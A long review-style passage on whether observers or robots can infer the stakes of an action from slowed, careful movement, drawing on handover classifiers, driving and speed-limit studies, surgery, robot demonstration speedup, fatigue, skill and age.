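In *Expressing and Inferring Action Carefulness in Human-to-Robot Handovers* (2023), Lastrico, Ferreira Duarte and colleagues used a later version of this classifier as 15 people handed cups to a robot arm. Handovers averaged 2.32 seconds with a nearly full cup and 1.62 seconds with an empty one. The classifier usually chose a label about a second before a full cup reached the robot. The researchers didn't let the robot act on the label, because a mistake could have spilled the water.

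The table includes three older collections of handovers on which the later version had also been tested.

| Task | Full cups labeled careful | Empty cups labeled not careful |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup on a shelf (earlier version) | 93% | 80% |
| Older handovers, first collection | 90% | 55% |
| Older handovers, second collection | 87% | 50% |
| Older handovers, third collection | 77% | 52% |
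| Handing a cup to a robot | 79% | 60% |

In the handovers, the classifier was usually right about full cups but did little better than guessing with empty ones. The researchers explain that people don't have to move an empty cup quickly, so some move it gently.

Such false alarms matter more when real danger is rare. Suppose one cup in 20 is full and the classifier does as well as it did with the robot. Out of 1,000 cups, it would label about 40 of the 50 full ones as careful, along with 380 of the 950 empty ones, so only about 9% of the cups labeled careful would be full.

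Full cups also weigh more than empty ones, and neither cup study separated weight from the risk of a spill. But weight probably doesn't explain much of the slowing, since an extra 500 grams made little difference to how people moved the glasses.

### What the labels leave out

All these classifiers choose between two labels for a familiar kind of object. They also calculate how closely a movement matches each label. A high score for the careful label means that the movement resembles the careful examples, which all came from full glasses or cups, so the score doesn't measure the degree of care or how bad a spill would be.

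None of the experiments varied how bad a spill would be. A full glass is more likely to spill than one holding coins, but a spill in a laboratory would only wet the table and perhaps embarrass the participant. The classifiers therefore learned how people move when a spill is likely. *Careful with That!* mentions fragility and sentimental value as other reasons for care, and the 2023 study suggests the method could work for fragile or dangerous objects, but neither tested this.

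Ferreira Duarte and colleagues used cups of different materials, partly to study fragility, and they write that people moved fragile cups more slowly. But their classifier only distinguishes full cups from empty ones, and a champagne cup differs from a plastic one in shape as well as material.

An experimenter could test whether people's movements reflect the severity of a possible loss by having them carry the same full glass over a bare table, a paperback and a laptop. If the movements differed, she could train a program to estimate the size of the loss instead of assigning a label. She would then need to test the program on people and objects that weren't in its training data.

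### How people interpret slow movement

*Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied what people infer from timing alone. A robot arm always carried a cup along the same path, but at different speeds and sometimes with pauses. In the first experiment, 61 people described the arm in their own words. Many called it careful, cautious or deliberate, and others called it hesitant or indecisive. Zhou and colleagues found it hard to separate the two groups of words.

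Another 40 people then rated four versions of the movement. When the arm moved more slowly, they thought the cup was heavier and the robot less confident, but not significantly less competent. Pauses made the robot seem less confident and less competent without making the cup seem heavier. Some participants said a pausing robot seemed to be planning or trying to locate something.

To explain the ratings of confidence, Zhou and colleagues built a model in which viewers infer the robot's confidence from its timing. The viewer assumes that the robot learns about its surroundings as it moves and tries to finish quickly and with little uncertainty, so a robot that starts out unsure needs more time. Across eight versions of the movement, the model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's average ratings. The researchers had fitted the model to those same ratings, but fitting it to random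 numbers gave an average correlation of only 0.3.

The model has no place for the stakes, and adding them shows why slowness is ambiguous. In a simplified version, the robot starts with an amount of knowledge c and gains one unit per second. If it takes T seconds, its total cost is

T + L/(c + T)

where L is how much its remaining uncertainty matters. The best time is √L − c. With L at 4 and c at 1, the robot should take 1 second. If it starts with half as much knowledge, it should take 1.5 seconds. It should also take 1.5 seconds if it starts with the same knowledge as before but L rises to 6.25. A viewer who sees only the timing can't tell whether the robot is less sure of itself or has more to lose.

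A similar problem appears in *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (Bector, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 55 people animations of a robot arm approaching an object in four ways, meant to look confident, curious, hesitant or fearful. The hesitant arm approached slowly, paused five times and backed away three times. Thirty-four people called it hesitant, but 14 called it fearful. When people described it in their own words, they most often called it "confused".

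The participants then compared pairs of animations that differed in one feature. Of the 55 participants, 54 thought the arm looked more hesitant when it backed away five times than when it did so once. Longer pauses also made it look more hesitant to 36 people, while five thought the opposite. But longer pauses and more retreats made the fearful arm look more fearful too, so neither feature distinguishes hesitation from fear.

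Bector and colleagues note that people saw all four animations together and could have matched some labels by elimination. "Careful" wasn't one of the labels, and nobody asked viewers what the arm might lose, so we can't tell from the study whether they would infer high stakes. Hesitation wouldn't be good evidence of high stakes either, since people also pause when two options are about equally good.

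The interpretation also depends on the setting. In *Dance2Hesitate*, Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues (2026) point out that a pause can suggest caution, uncertainty or yielding to someone else in one situation and a malfunction in another.

### Judging danger from the surroundings

People can see that an action is dangerous even when the movement itself doesn't change, and even one-year-olds seem able to do this. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) showed infants a cartoon character that jumped over trenches to reach other characters. The trenches were equally wide but differed in depth. Every jump followed the same path and succeeded, so infants could judge how bad a fall would be only from the depth.

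In the first experiment, 32 thirteen-month-olds saw the character jump a shallow trench to reach one goal but refuse to jump a medium one. To reach the other goal, it jumped a medium trench but refused to jump a deep one. The trenches then disappeared, and the character chose between the two goals. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. These infants looked for an average of 24.6 seconds when the character chose the goal for which it had risked less, and 21.5 seconds when it chose the other. They seem to have worked out from the danger the character accepted which goal it valued more.

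The second experiment tested whether infants expect others to avoid danger. Thirty infants saw the character choose between a deep trench and a shallow one with similar goals behind them, and they looked about five seconds longer when it jumped the deep one. They had earlier watched a ball shatter in a deep trench, so they might have learned during the experiment that deep trenches are bad. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 42 more infants and a soft ball that sprang back into shape, and found nearly the same difference in looking time.

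The infants might have looked longer at the deep jump because they were worried about the character, even if they had no expectation about its choice. Liu and colleagues think this is unlikely, because infants in the first experiment didn't look longer at deeper jumps when the character had no alternative. Ten-month-olds gave inconsistent results on the same tests. One group looked longer at the deep jump in the laboratory, but another group tested online didn't.

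These infants inferred the value of a goal from a danger they could see. A robot watching the woman with the cup has a different task, because it can see the laptop but not how bad a spill would be for her. The infants also only had to tell which goal was worth more.

In *What Could Go Wrong*, Gjata, Ullman and colleagues (2022) asked 108 adults for graded judgments about similar trenches. When adults knew how much the character liked an object, they readily predicted how deep a trench it would jump. Each step up a seven-point scale of liking raised their answer by about 12 points out of 100. They found it harder to infer liking from the depth of a jump. Each extra unit of depth the character accepted raised their estimates of how much it liked the object by only 2.8 points out of 100, or about 11 points from the shallowest to the deepest accepted jump.

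Thirty-six children aged six and seven also predicted that the character would accept more danger for things it liked more. But their estimates of how much it liked an object didn't reliably rise with the danger it accepted. They may have misunderstood the question, which was how the character felt about "this thing".

People's answers also followed the depth of the trench more closely than their own ratings of how bad the character would feel. Gjata and colleagues caution that they hadn't designed the experiment to separate the two. If people do judge others' dangers this way, they would probably see that coffee threatens a laptop, but might not realize that this laptop holds the only copy of someone's thesis. They could pick up on the extra danger from her movements only if she took more care than people usually do around laptops.

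### Movements made for a watcher

People may also move differently because someone is watching. In the 2023 handovers, people slowed down even before touching a full cup. Their hands' top speed while reaching for it was about 0.2 meters per second lower than for an empty one. The researchers hadn't seen this in earlier work. They suggest this happened because people were standing up, or because they were working with the robot and made their movements easier to read. They didn't test either explanation.

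*Dance2Hesitate* shows that people can vary the hesitancy of a movement on purpose. Fourteen dancers reached toward a tower of wooden blocks with slight, significant or extreme hesitancy, and 11 of them also guided a robot arm toward it at the same three levels. The tower and the starting position stayed the same, so the differences came from the instructions. A program that treated hesitation as a sign of stakes would wrongly rate the tower as more valuable when the dancers hesitated more.

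Someone teaching a robot has a similar reason to exaggerate. If the woman wants the robot to notice the laptop, she might slow down more than she would alone. Under the earlier halving curve, two extra units of care would make a spill seem four times as bad as it is. Comparing her trips past the laptop and the cushion wouldn't remove this error, because she has little reason to exaggerate beside the cushion.

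Exaggeration could still be useful to a robot that only needs to know where to be careful. Lastrico and colleagues expected that people might show their care more openly, making it easier to recognize, when they were interacting with the robot than when it was only observing them. A person could also use different degrees of hesitation to tell a robot how serious several dangers are. But the robot would first have to learn what that person means by each degree, since an extreme hesitation doesn't correspond to a fixed number of seconds or dollars.

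To measure how much people exaggerate, a researcher could film them carrying the same cups past the same objects, first alone and then while teaching a robot. If someone slows down much more beside a laptop when she is teaching, the robot should subtract the extra slowing before using her speed to estimate the loss a spill would cause.

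## Driving, surgery and recorded robot demonstrations

The losses in laboratory experiments are usually small, but drivers and surgeons can kill someone by moving carelessly. However, no experimenter sets the stakes for them, so it is harder to tell why a driver or surgeon slowed down.

### The value of a life from a speed limit

Slower driving takes more time and kills fewer people, so the speeds people accept should show how much time they would give up to prevent a death. To infer this, an observer has to know how many deaths a given reduction in speed prevents, and ordinary traffic records can be badly misleading about that number.

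*Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) compared travel times and deaths on American highways from 1982 to 1993. A simple comparison showed almost no relationship between the two, probably because people slow down when a road is unsafe, as in bad weather, which hides the lives that slowing down saves. A robot that compared people's slow and fast trips with a cup could likewise miss the spills that slowing down prevents. If people slow down where spills are likely, their slow trips might end in as many spills as their fast ones.

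Ashenfelter and Greenstone needed speeds to change for a reason unrelated to how dangerous each road was, so they used a change in the law. In 1974, Congress imposed a national limit of 55 miles per hour to save fuel. In 1987, it let states raise the limit to 65 on rural interstate highways only, and 40 did so immediately. The study covers 21 of these states and seven that kept the old limit. It also uses other highways in the same states, where the limit had to stay at 55, as a comparison.

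From 1982 to 1986, traffic on rural interstates in the 21 states added up to 6.122 billion hours of travel, and 5,187 people died there. That is about 1.18 million hours for each death. When the limit rose, each 1% increase in deaths came with a 0.113% reduction in travel time. One extra death therefore saved

0.00113 × 1,180,000 / 0.01 ≈ 133,000 hours

At the average wage of $12.33 an hour, in 1997 dollars, this time was worth about $1.64 million. Including the other highways lowers the figure to $1.44 million.

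A state that accepted this exchange must have valued a life at less than the time gained, so the result is an upper bound on the value of a life. The woman with the cup sets the same kind of bound when she accepts a risky shortcut. The argument assumes that lawmakers knew the risks and acted as a typical voter would have wanted. Ashenfelter and Greenstone find this plausible, partly because a widely circulated 1984 report had described the effects of higher limits. In an earlier paper, *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (2002), they also tried to estimate the value itself, rather than an upper bound, by looking at which states had raised their limits. The estimates were mostly below $1.54 million but very imprecise.

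The calculation works because it measures both quantities the care equation requires, the burden of care and the change in risk. Measuring the change in risk took an enormous amount of data. When Ashenfelter and Greenstone repeated the calculation for each state separately, the results ranged from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, and chance could explain all of the variation. Several years of traffic data from a whole state were too little to show how much safer slowing down is. A few recordings of one person with a cup are certainly too little as well, so a robot would have to learn the failure curve some other way.

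### Whose time and whose loss

van Benthem (2015), in *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, examined the same policy in California, Oregon and Washington using more detailed records. Raising the limit by 10 miles per hour increased actual speeds by only 3 to 4, but it increased fatal accidents by 34% to 60%. The study then asked how low the value of a life would have to be for the faster driving to be worthwhile.

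For a driver who counted only her own time, fuel and risk of injury, the answer was about $6.0 million or less. For society, which also had to count pollution and harm to other road users, it was between $0.9 million and $2.0 million. Driving faster could therefore make sense for an individual even though it did more harm than good overall.

The difference matters when inferring severity from care, because people may care little about losses that fall on others. If the woman carries her coffee past a colleague's laptop, her speed shows how much she minds a spill, which may be much less than the colleague would. A robot that learned from her might be less careful than the colleague would want.

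The answer also depended heavily on the value of time. Van Benthem first valued an hour at the average wage after tax. Under US Department of Transportation guidelines, which value personal travel at 60% of the wage, the driver's figure fell from $6.0 million to $2.36 million. The drop was so large because the value of the time saved must also cover extra fuel and lesser injuries, and only the remainder is weighed against the risk of death. A 10% error in the price of care changes the inferred loss by 10% in the earlier equation, but it can change the loss by much more when care has several benefits at once.

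### Separating probability from severity in a driver model

While speed limits concern whole states, Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, try to explain how a single driver steers and brakes. Their model divides the road ahead into a grid. It gives each square one number for how likely the driver thinks the car is to end up there in the next few seconds and another for how bad that would be. It then multiplies the two numbers for each square and adds the results to get the perceived risk.

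The likely positions lie along the car's predicted path and spread out further when the car goes faster or turns more sharply. The simulated driver has a preferred speed and a risk threshold. If the risk exceeds the threshold, the driver first tries to steer away from the danger and slows down only if steering isn't enough.

To choose realistic numbers, the researchers had one 25-year-old man drive a simulated track 20 times, ten at his normal speed and ten at a faster one. They set the penalty for leaving the road at 500, then used a computer search to find the penalty for hitting a car that best fitted his normal driving, which was 2,500. With these numbers, the model reproduced many trends from other studies, such as slowing down in narrow lanes and moving away from parked cars.

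Fixing one cost at 500 sets the overall scale, as in the earlier cost models, but the ratio between the costs still depends on how the driver's uncertainty spreads across the road. We therefore can't conclude that he considered hitting a car exactly five times as bad as leaving the road.

Suppose a driver passes a single object at the distance where the risk just equals her threshold. If the likelihood of drifting sideways follows a bell curve, then

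S/C = e^(d²/(2σ²))

where S is the severity, C is the threshold, d is her margin and σ is the spread of the curve. With a margin of 1 meter and a spread of 0.5 meters, S is 7.4 times C. If the spread is really 0.4 meters, S is 23 times C, and if it is 0.6 meters, only 4 times. An observer who misjudged her uncertainty by 10 centimeters would get the severity wrong by a factor of two or three.

Other road users make it even harder to separate the two factors. The likelihoods in the 2020 model describe only where the driver's own car might go. If a driver leaves more room for a cyclist than for a parked car, the model can only represent the extra room as greater severity of hitting a cyclist, even if the driver was only worried that the cyclist would swerve. Kolekar and colleagues acknowledge that they left out this kind of uncertainty.

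An earlier model by the same researchers has the opposite limitation. In *A human-like steering model* (Kolekar, De Winter and Abbink, 2017), a simulated driver who dislikes variability gives an unpredictable obstacle more room than a steady one, but treats a wooden box and a pedestrian of the same size alike if their positions are equally uncertain. This model would explain a wide margin by the chance that the obstacle moves, while the later model would explain it by the harm a collision would do.

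Dangers that stay still can help tell these explanations apart. Both papers cite a simulator experiment in which people drove along a road with water on one side and grass on the other. They kept closer to the grass, and drove more slowly when there was water on both sides. Neither the water nor the grass could move, so the drivers probably kept closer to the grass because going into the water would be worse. But the experiment compared only two dangers, and nobody had measured how much worse the drivers thought the water was.

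### Comparing one driver with another

When the volunteer was asked to hurry and drove faster, the researchers kept the costs the same because only his instructions had changed. Instead, they raised the risk threshold from 3,000 to 5,200 and fitted a higher preferred speed. An observer who hadn't heard the instructions might have kept the threshold at 3,000. To explain the same driving, he would have had to cut the cost of hitting a car from 2,500 to about 1,440, which would wrongly imply that crashes had become less harmful.

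Researchers can only guess which number in their models differs from person to person. Kolekar and colleagues assume that the costs are the same for everyone. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* likewise assumes, for simplicity, that drivers perceive risk in the same way and differ only in their thresholds. By contrast, *Quantifying the Individual Differences of Driver' Risk Perception* (2022) fits a separate "damage scale" to each driver. A driver who keeps a wide margin could therefore appear to tolerate less risk in one model and to expect more damage in another.

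If drivers do use a threshold, an observer can learn how bad a crash would be only from the moments when the danger is great enough to make them respond, which excludes much of their driving. On a wide, empty road, for example, Kolekar and colleagues' simulated driver lets the car drift within its lane because the risk is below its threshold.

### Surgeons who slow down at critical moments

Experienced surgeons also seem to save their care for particular moments. Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010), in *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, studied how experts, who do much of their work automatically, switch to a more effortful way of working when they need to. They interviewed 28 surgeons for an hour each and watched 29 operations, totaling 147 hours, by five surgeons who operate on the liver, pancreas and bile ducts.

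The Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA), which advises doctors on legal and safety matters, says unexpected bleeding and unusual anatomy are typical reasons to make this switch. Neither changes the stakes alone. Unusual anatomy makes a surgeon more likely to cut the wrong structure, but a cut bile duct does the same harm wherever it is. Bleeding can threaten the patient and also make it harder for the surgeon to see. To isolate severity, an observer would have to compare steps that are equally difficult and uncertain, such as working beside a minor vein and beside a major one.

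Average speed would not show most of this slowing. If a surgeon spends four minutes instead of two on one step of a two-hour operation, the whole operation takes less than 2% longer, and she might easily make up that time during the routine parts. An operation can therefore be fast overall even if the surgeon was very careful during part of it. Aslow operation may simply mean that the surgeon has had less practice.

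In a companion paper, *'Slowing Down When You Should'* (Moulton, Regehr and colleagues, 2010), "slowing down" refers to the change from automatic to effortful work. A surgeon could pay closer attention without moving her hands more slowly, and a motion tracker would then record nothing unusual.

The interviews have another limitation. The researchers chose surgeons with a reputation for excellent judgment, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*. Less capable surgeons may slow down at the wrong moments, or not at all, and a robot that learned from them would misjudge which steps were dangerous.

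A later project from Moulton Lab tried to locate these moments more systematically. Ten surgeons, who had each performed more than 250 keyhole gallbladder removals, watched edited videos of the operation and said what they were thinking. The researchers then searched the transcripts for signs of slowing down. This method shows when an expert becomes wary, but not how her instruments would move. An experimenter could track the instruments in the videos and check whether the operating surgeon slowed down at the moments that worried the viewers. If she did, the experimenter could then test whether she slowed down more when a mistake would do more harm.

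### How speeding up recordings changes signs of care

A robot's training data could preserve this selective slowing, because it records a person's movements from moment to moment. But speeding up the recordings can remove or distort the slowing.

*DemoSpeedup* trains a program on the original recordings, then samples many actions the program might take at each moment. Where the samples agree closely, people probably all moved in much the same way, which the method treats as a sign that the task needs precision. Where the samples vary, the method treats the exact movement as unimportant and speeds up the recording more.

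Across 11 simulated tasks, robots of one type trained on the sped-up recordings succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 77% for those trained on the originals, and took about half as long. A real robot sorted yogurt bottles in 20 seconds instead of 57 and made slightly fewer mistakes. Slow recordings can be harder to learn from because so little changes from one frame to the next, so engineers have a reason to speed them up even when they don't need the robot to work faster.

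The method also preserves some forms of care, such as the precision with which people drew the robot's gripper away from a plate without knocking it over. But people can pass a laptop safely at many different distances. If each demonstrator took a slightly different route, the samples would vary and the method might classify this stretch as unimportant, however slowly everyone had moved.

Suppose the woman moves the cup at 0.4 meters per second over the clear desk and 0.3 beside the laptop. If the program triples her speed everywhere, she still appears to slow down by 25%, but a robot that copies the result will carry coffee past the laptop at 0.9 meters per second. If the program detects the need for precision and multiplies her speed by only 1.5 beside the laptop, the two speeds become 1.2 and 0.45 meters per second. She now appears to slow down by 62%, and an observer who took that as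 her real slowdown would greatly overestimate the loss from a spill.

Deleting frames in which the arm hardly moves would also shorten a recording. This would preserve the arm's route but remove any pause beside the laptop.

### Rewarding speed while counting all failures alike

*SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the trained robot move faster without changing the pace of the recordings. The system ran real robots at up to 3.2 times the speed of the demonstrations. It slows down when the path is complicated or when the gripper is about to open or close. Carrying a cup smoothly past a laptop meets neither condition, so the robot would do it at full speed, even if every demonstrator had slowed down there.

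The study's main score rewards quick successes and penalizes every failure equally. In Square, a simulated task that requires precise movements, running an ordinary control program faster cut its success rate from 83% to 55% but raised its score from 0.10 to 0.15. SAIL succeeded 86% of the time but scored only 0.13, because it took almost twice as long as the sped-up program.

Such a score suits a task where a failure wastes a few seconds. Whether it suits other tasks depends on how bad a failure is. In another simulated task, in which the robot had to move a can, the ordinary program succeeded 97% of the time and took 5.52 seconds, while SAIL succeeded 92% of the time and took 1.81 seconds. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the ordinary program has 10.5 successes and 0.3 failures a minute, and SAIL has 30.5 successes and 2.7 failures. SAIL is then the better choice only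 if the harm from one failure is less than the benefit from about 8.6 successes.

That seems likely for cans, although Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues note that moving faster sometimes made the robot throw the can out of its workspace. It is almost certainly false for cups of coffee near a laptop. A robot trained to maximize this score would have no reason to move more carefully around the laptop than around the cushion.

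### What makes a recorded segment slow

People recording robot demonstrations can slow down because a task needs precision, because it is dangerous or because the controls are awkward, and the recordings rarely show which. *DemoSpeedup* reports that even people with more than 100 hours of practice struggled to move robot arms as fluently as their own hands. They often couldn't see the whole scene or feel what they were touching, and the equipment responded with a delay. These problems slow people down whether or not anything valuable is nearby.

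The controls can also change how a person's slowing appears in the recording. Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues note that the arm doesn't exactly follow the operator's commands, because engineers often make its response gentle so that it feels smooth to use. SAIL learns from where the arm went, which makes sense for a robot that has to repeat the movement. But a gentle response could smooth out a brief hesitation, so someone studying care should also keep the commands.

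Most of these tasks involve little danger. In one *DemoSpeedup* task, the robot picks up a toy bomb and detaches its battery wire. The original robot averaged 42 seconds when it succeeded. Nobody would have been hurt if it failed, so the slow pace reflects the difficulty of the task and the controls. An observer who knew only that the object was a bomb might think the robot moved slowly because of the danger.

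An experimenter could separate the three causes of slowing by having the same people do a task by hand and through the robot, with both a valuable object and a worthless copy of the same shape and weight. Slowing only with the robot would come mainly from the controls. Slowing both by hand and with the robot, whatever the object's value, would come mainly from the need for precision. Only the additional slowing around the valuable object would be evidence of stakes, and to measure it the experimenter would have to keep the original timing of every recording.

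## Fatigue, skill, unfamiliarity and other causes of slow movement

Even with its original timing, a recording doesn't show whether the woman with the cup has been working all day, has never held that cup before or always moves slowly. Any of these would slow her down even if the desk were empty. They also affect things such as how much her movements vary and whether she speeds up with practice, so an observer who measures those too has some chance of telling the causes apart.

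### Tired muscles

Muscle fatigue is a loss of the ability to produce force after exercise, according to *The Effects of Varying Intensities of Unilateral Handgrip Fatigue on Bilateral Movement*. In *Fatigue, induced via repetitive upper-limb motor tasks, influences trunk and shoulder kinematics*, Dupuis, Sole and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 40 healthy people into two groups and had one group tire their arms with repeated movements. Both groups reached for four targets in virtual reality before and after. The tired group ended their reaches as accurately as before but moved more slowly, while the rested group improved.

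The tired people would have looked careful to an observer. They may have slowed down to stay accurate, but they had no more to lose than before. Comparing them only with their own earlier performance would understate the effect of fatigue, because without it they would probably have improved with practice.

Fatigue can also make people slower and less accurate, as it did in *The effect of a task-specific training on upper limb performance and kinematics*. By the fifth day, people who had trained on the task moved faster than at the start, whether rested or tired, but fatigue harmed their accuracy as much as it did untrained people's. Someone who slows down because of the stakes should normally make fewer errors, so slower movement with more errors suggests fatigue.

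Fatigue in one arm can affect how the other arm moves. In *Impact of fatigue at the shoulder on the contralateral upper limb kinematics*, people with one tired shoulder made larger errors with the other arm and, unlike rested people, didn't get faster with practice. The woman might therefore carry her coffee less accurately in her right hand after carrying a heavy bag in her left.

Exertion doesn't always slow people down. In Smith and Claytor (2018), *An acute bout of aerobic exercise reduces movement time*, 19 people did a pointing task before and after moderate exercise and, on another occasion, before and after rest. Exercise reduced their movement time by an average of 208 milliseconds. In *Signatures of movement variability anticipate hand speed according to levels of intent*, people threw 100 jabs in a row, and their top speed did not differ between the first ten and the last ten.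 Only their fast movements back to the starting position changed in duration.

People also cope with tired muscles in different ways, as *Proximal and distal muscle fatigue differentially affect movement coordination* found in a study of ratchet wrench use. An observer therefore can't correct for fatigue by subtracting a standard amount for each hour of work.

### Tired minds

Hard thinking can also slow the hand. In *Persistence of Mental Fatigue on Motor Control*, Jacquet, Poulin-Charronnat and colleagues (2021) had 15 people spend 32 minutes remembering letters and classifying digits in quick succession. Once before this task and three times after it, the participants pointed at 40 targets as quickly and accurately as they could.

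Participants pointed about as quickly immediately after the task as before it, but were significantly slower 20 minutes later. They did not make more errors. By then they said they felt less tired than right after the task, so asking people how tired they are may not reveal how much fatigue is slowing them.

The experiment had no comparison group that skipped the mental task, so boredom with the pointing might have caused some of the slowing. But in a pilot experiment, people did five rounds of pointing after a shorter mental task and didn't slow down.

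Earlier results, reviewed by Jacquet and colleagues, aren't very consistent either. In one experiment, 90 minutes of mental work made pointing movements take 9% longer, for both easy and difficult targets. In another, movements took 6% longer, but the effect was gone by the second movement.

Fatigue may delay the start of a movement more than it slows the movement itself. In *Response conflicts in visually guided movements under mental fatigue* (Csathó, Van der Linden and colleagues, 2026), 26 people pointed with a computer mouse for about 30 minutes without a break. They started moving later in the last ten minutes than in the first ten, but their movements took about as long.

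The experimenters then falsely told the participants that they could finish much sooner if they were faster and more accurate. The participants started sooner and moved faster, so at least part of their slowing came from unwillingness to make an effort, not from an inability to move faster. Giving a tired person more to gain can therefore speed her up, and an observer who looks for slowness as a sign of high stakes would misread her.

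Mental fatigue can even make people hasty. In *An Electromyographic Analysis of the Effects of Cognitive Fatigue*, people responded sooner as the task went on, but they more often began to activate the wrong muscles, and some of their errors were quick guesses. They seem to have been trying less hard. Mental fatigue may not impair the hand itself, since *Tremor, finger and hand dexterity and force steadiness, do not change* found no loss of steadiness or dexterity afterward.

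### Skill

Someone who slows down to be more accurate moves along her speed-accuracy curve. Practice changes the curve, so she can be more accurate at the same speed.

In *How is a motor skill learned*, Shmuelof, Krakauer and Mazzoni (2012) had people steer a cursor through a curved channel by turning their wrists. People who practiced within a limited range of speeds improved across the whole speed-accuracy curve, mainly because their movements varied less from one attempt to the next, while their average path hardly changed.

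Shmuelof, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *The neural correlates of learned motor acuity*, repeated the task with 13 people and a channel 7 millimeters wide. People practiced movements lasting 0.52 to 0.78 seconds on three days. Afterward they did better at all five speeds tested, with movements lasting from less than half a second to well over a second. They also did the task in a brain scanner, where each movement had to take about a second and a half. After training, they stayed inside the channel more often, but their movement time, top speed and average path were the same, so an observer who recorded only speed would have missed the improvement.

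Skill changes how much care is worth taking. On the earlier curve, where each unit of care halves the chance of failure, a beginner who stands to lose 92 points takes 4 units and fails 1.6% of the time. Suppose practice makes each unit cut that chance to a quarter instead. With the same 92 points at stake, she should now take only 2.5 units, so she moves faster, and she will fail 0.8% of the time. An observer who still used the beginner's curve would conclude from those 2.5 units that she stood to lose only about 33 points.

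Practice can also shrink a person's margin. In *Improvement of speed-accuracy tradeoff during practice of a point-to-point task* (2023), Kasiri, Biffi and colleagues asked 21 children and adolescents to carry a marble in a spoon between two targets 20 centimeters apart, as fast as they could without dropping it. Thirteen of them had dystonia, a disorder that makes movements more variable. Everyone moved more slowly with shallower spoons.

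Over five days of practice, both groups got faster. The healthy children did so partly by letting the marble roll closer to the edge, perhaps because they had become more confident. The only penalty was having to repeat a trial after more than two drops, and it stayed the same throughout. A robot that inferred the stakes from their shrinking margin would have wrongly concluded that dropping the marble mattered less on the fifth day than on the first.

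The children with dystonia kept a smaller margin from the start, probably because they couldn't hold the marble as steady. They improved mostly by moving more smoothly. Their small margin reflects the limits of their control and isn't evidence that they cared less about the marble.

Errors can help an observer recognize skill. *Learning fast accurate movements requires intact frontostriatal circuits* counts an improvement as learning only if people become both faster and more accurate. It treats a gain in one at the expense of the other as a tradeoff. This test would miss people who become more accurate but not faster, as in *Neuromotor Noise Is Malleable by Amplifying Perceived Errors*, where six days of throwing practice reduced errors without changing the speed of the throws.

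### Unfamiliar objects and controls

A person using an unfamiliar tool is slow at first even if she is generally skillful. In *Investigating Different Levels of Bimanual Interaction With a Novel Motor Learning Task*, 40 people learned a new two-handed task. Between their first and last attempts, the average drop in movement time was 1.31 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, and the average drop in errors was 1.43 times. If the changes follow a bell curve, about nine in ten people got faster, even though the stakes stayed the same.

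How quickly the slowness fades depends on the object. In *Acquisition of chopstick-operation skills with the non-dominant hand*, people trained for six weeks to use chopsticks with their non-dominant hand. They were moving sponges faster by the midpoint, but got faster with marbles only later. Someone who is still slow with marbles after several weeks may just need more practice.

An observer could therefore discard the first few attempts with any new object, or wait until the person stops getting faster. But people can also get used to a danger, as they seemed to on the virtual plank, so an observer who waits may miss some slowing that was a response to the stakes. To check, the observer could let the person practice with the cup on an empty desk before bringing in the laptop. She would already be used to the cup, so any slowing that then faded would be related to the laptop.

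### Age

Older people generally move more slowly. In *Effort cost of reaching prompts vigor reduction in older adults*, Summerside, Courter and colleagues measured the energy people used while reaching and found that older adults used more than young adults at the same speed. When a reach earned a larger reward, both groups started sooner, but the older adults reached hardly any faster.

Young adults behaved much the same way when the experimenters made reaching more tiring. CU Boulder's *why do we move slower older we get* (2024) says that "just a few extra pounds" were enough to have this effect. Older people's earlier starts show that they cared about the reward, which an observer who looked only at hand speed might miss.

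If a reach takes an older person 20% more effort, then by the earlier formula for the best duration, 2b/α, she should take 20% longer over it. An observer who didn't know about the extra effort would have to assume that the reward was worth a sixth less to her.

Older people's movements are also less precise. In a tracking task in *Slower Visuomotor Corrections with Unchanged Latency are Consistent with Optimal Adaptation*, they moved their hands more than young people did but followed the target less well. They began correcting their errors as promptly as young people did but made the corrections more slowly. As the title suggests, correcting more slowly may be the best way to cope with a noisier body.

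An older person may therefore have good reason to take more care over the same loss. She may also be saving energy. *Comparing arm to whole-body motor control disambiguates age-related deterioration from compensation* cites studies suggesting that older adults prioritize efficiency over precision. The two explanations predict different margins, since only someone allowing for her own imprecision has a reason to keep further away. The older adults who stepped higher over a dowel rod fit the imprecision explanation better, because lifting a foot higher takes more energy.

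### Individual pace and caution

People of the same age also differ greatly. In *Vigour of self-paced reaching movement* (2018), Berret, Castanier and colleagues asked 38 people to point at large targets at a comfortable pace. The slowest averaged 20 degrees of arm rotation per second and the fastest 84. If the fastest person had halved her speed beside a laptop, she would still have moved about as fast as the average person with no laptop nearby.

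Differences between people accounted for 72% of the variation in vigor, differences between one person's sessions for 11%, and differences between blocks within a session for 17%. A baseline for each person would therefore remove most of the variation, but it should come from the same session if possible.

This personal pace seems stable in other ways too. In *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction*, people who moved vigorously without resistance also tended to do so against two levels of resistance. *The effect of the preferred hand on drawing movement* found that people's top speed didn't depend on which hand they used.

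A fast pace does not necessarily mean that a person values her time highly, so it is an unreliable measure of what the time she spends on care is worth to her. Berret and colleagues give a similar warning. Two people can value time equally but move at different speeds because one has a heavier arm. People also differ in how much they mind effort. In *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort*, some people treated effort as worse than the energy it used would suggest, and an equal number treated it as less bad.

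Illness can also change a person's usual pace. *Moving, fast and slow* (Herz and Brown, 2023) suggests that people with Parkinson's disease move slowly partly because of how effort and reward affect their choice of speed. An observer can't infer anything about a particular object from the general slowness of such a person passing it.

Caution is also a lasting trait, separate from pace. Kangur and colleagues found that people who adjusted their reaches most around obstacles also looked at obstacles more when walking. Two people who normally move at the same pace might therefore slow down by different amounts beside the same laptop, even if they value it equally. To allow for this, the observer would need to see how each person responds to at least one hazard of known severity.

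### Poor visibility and threatening objects

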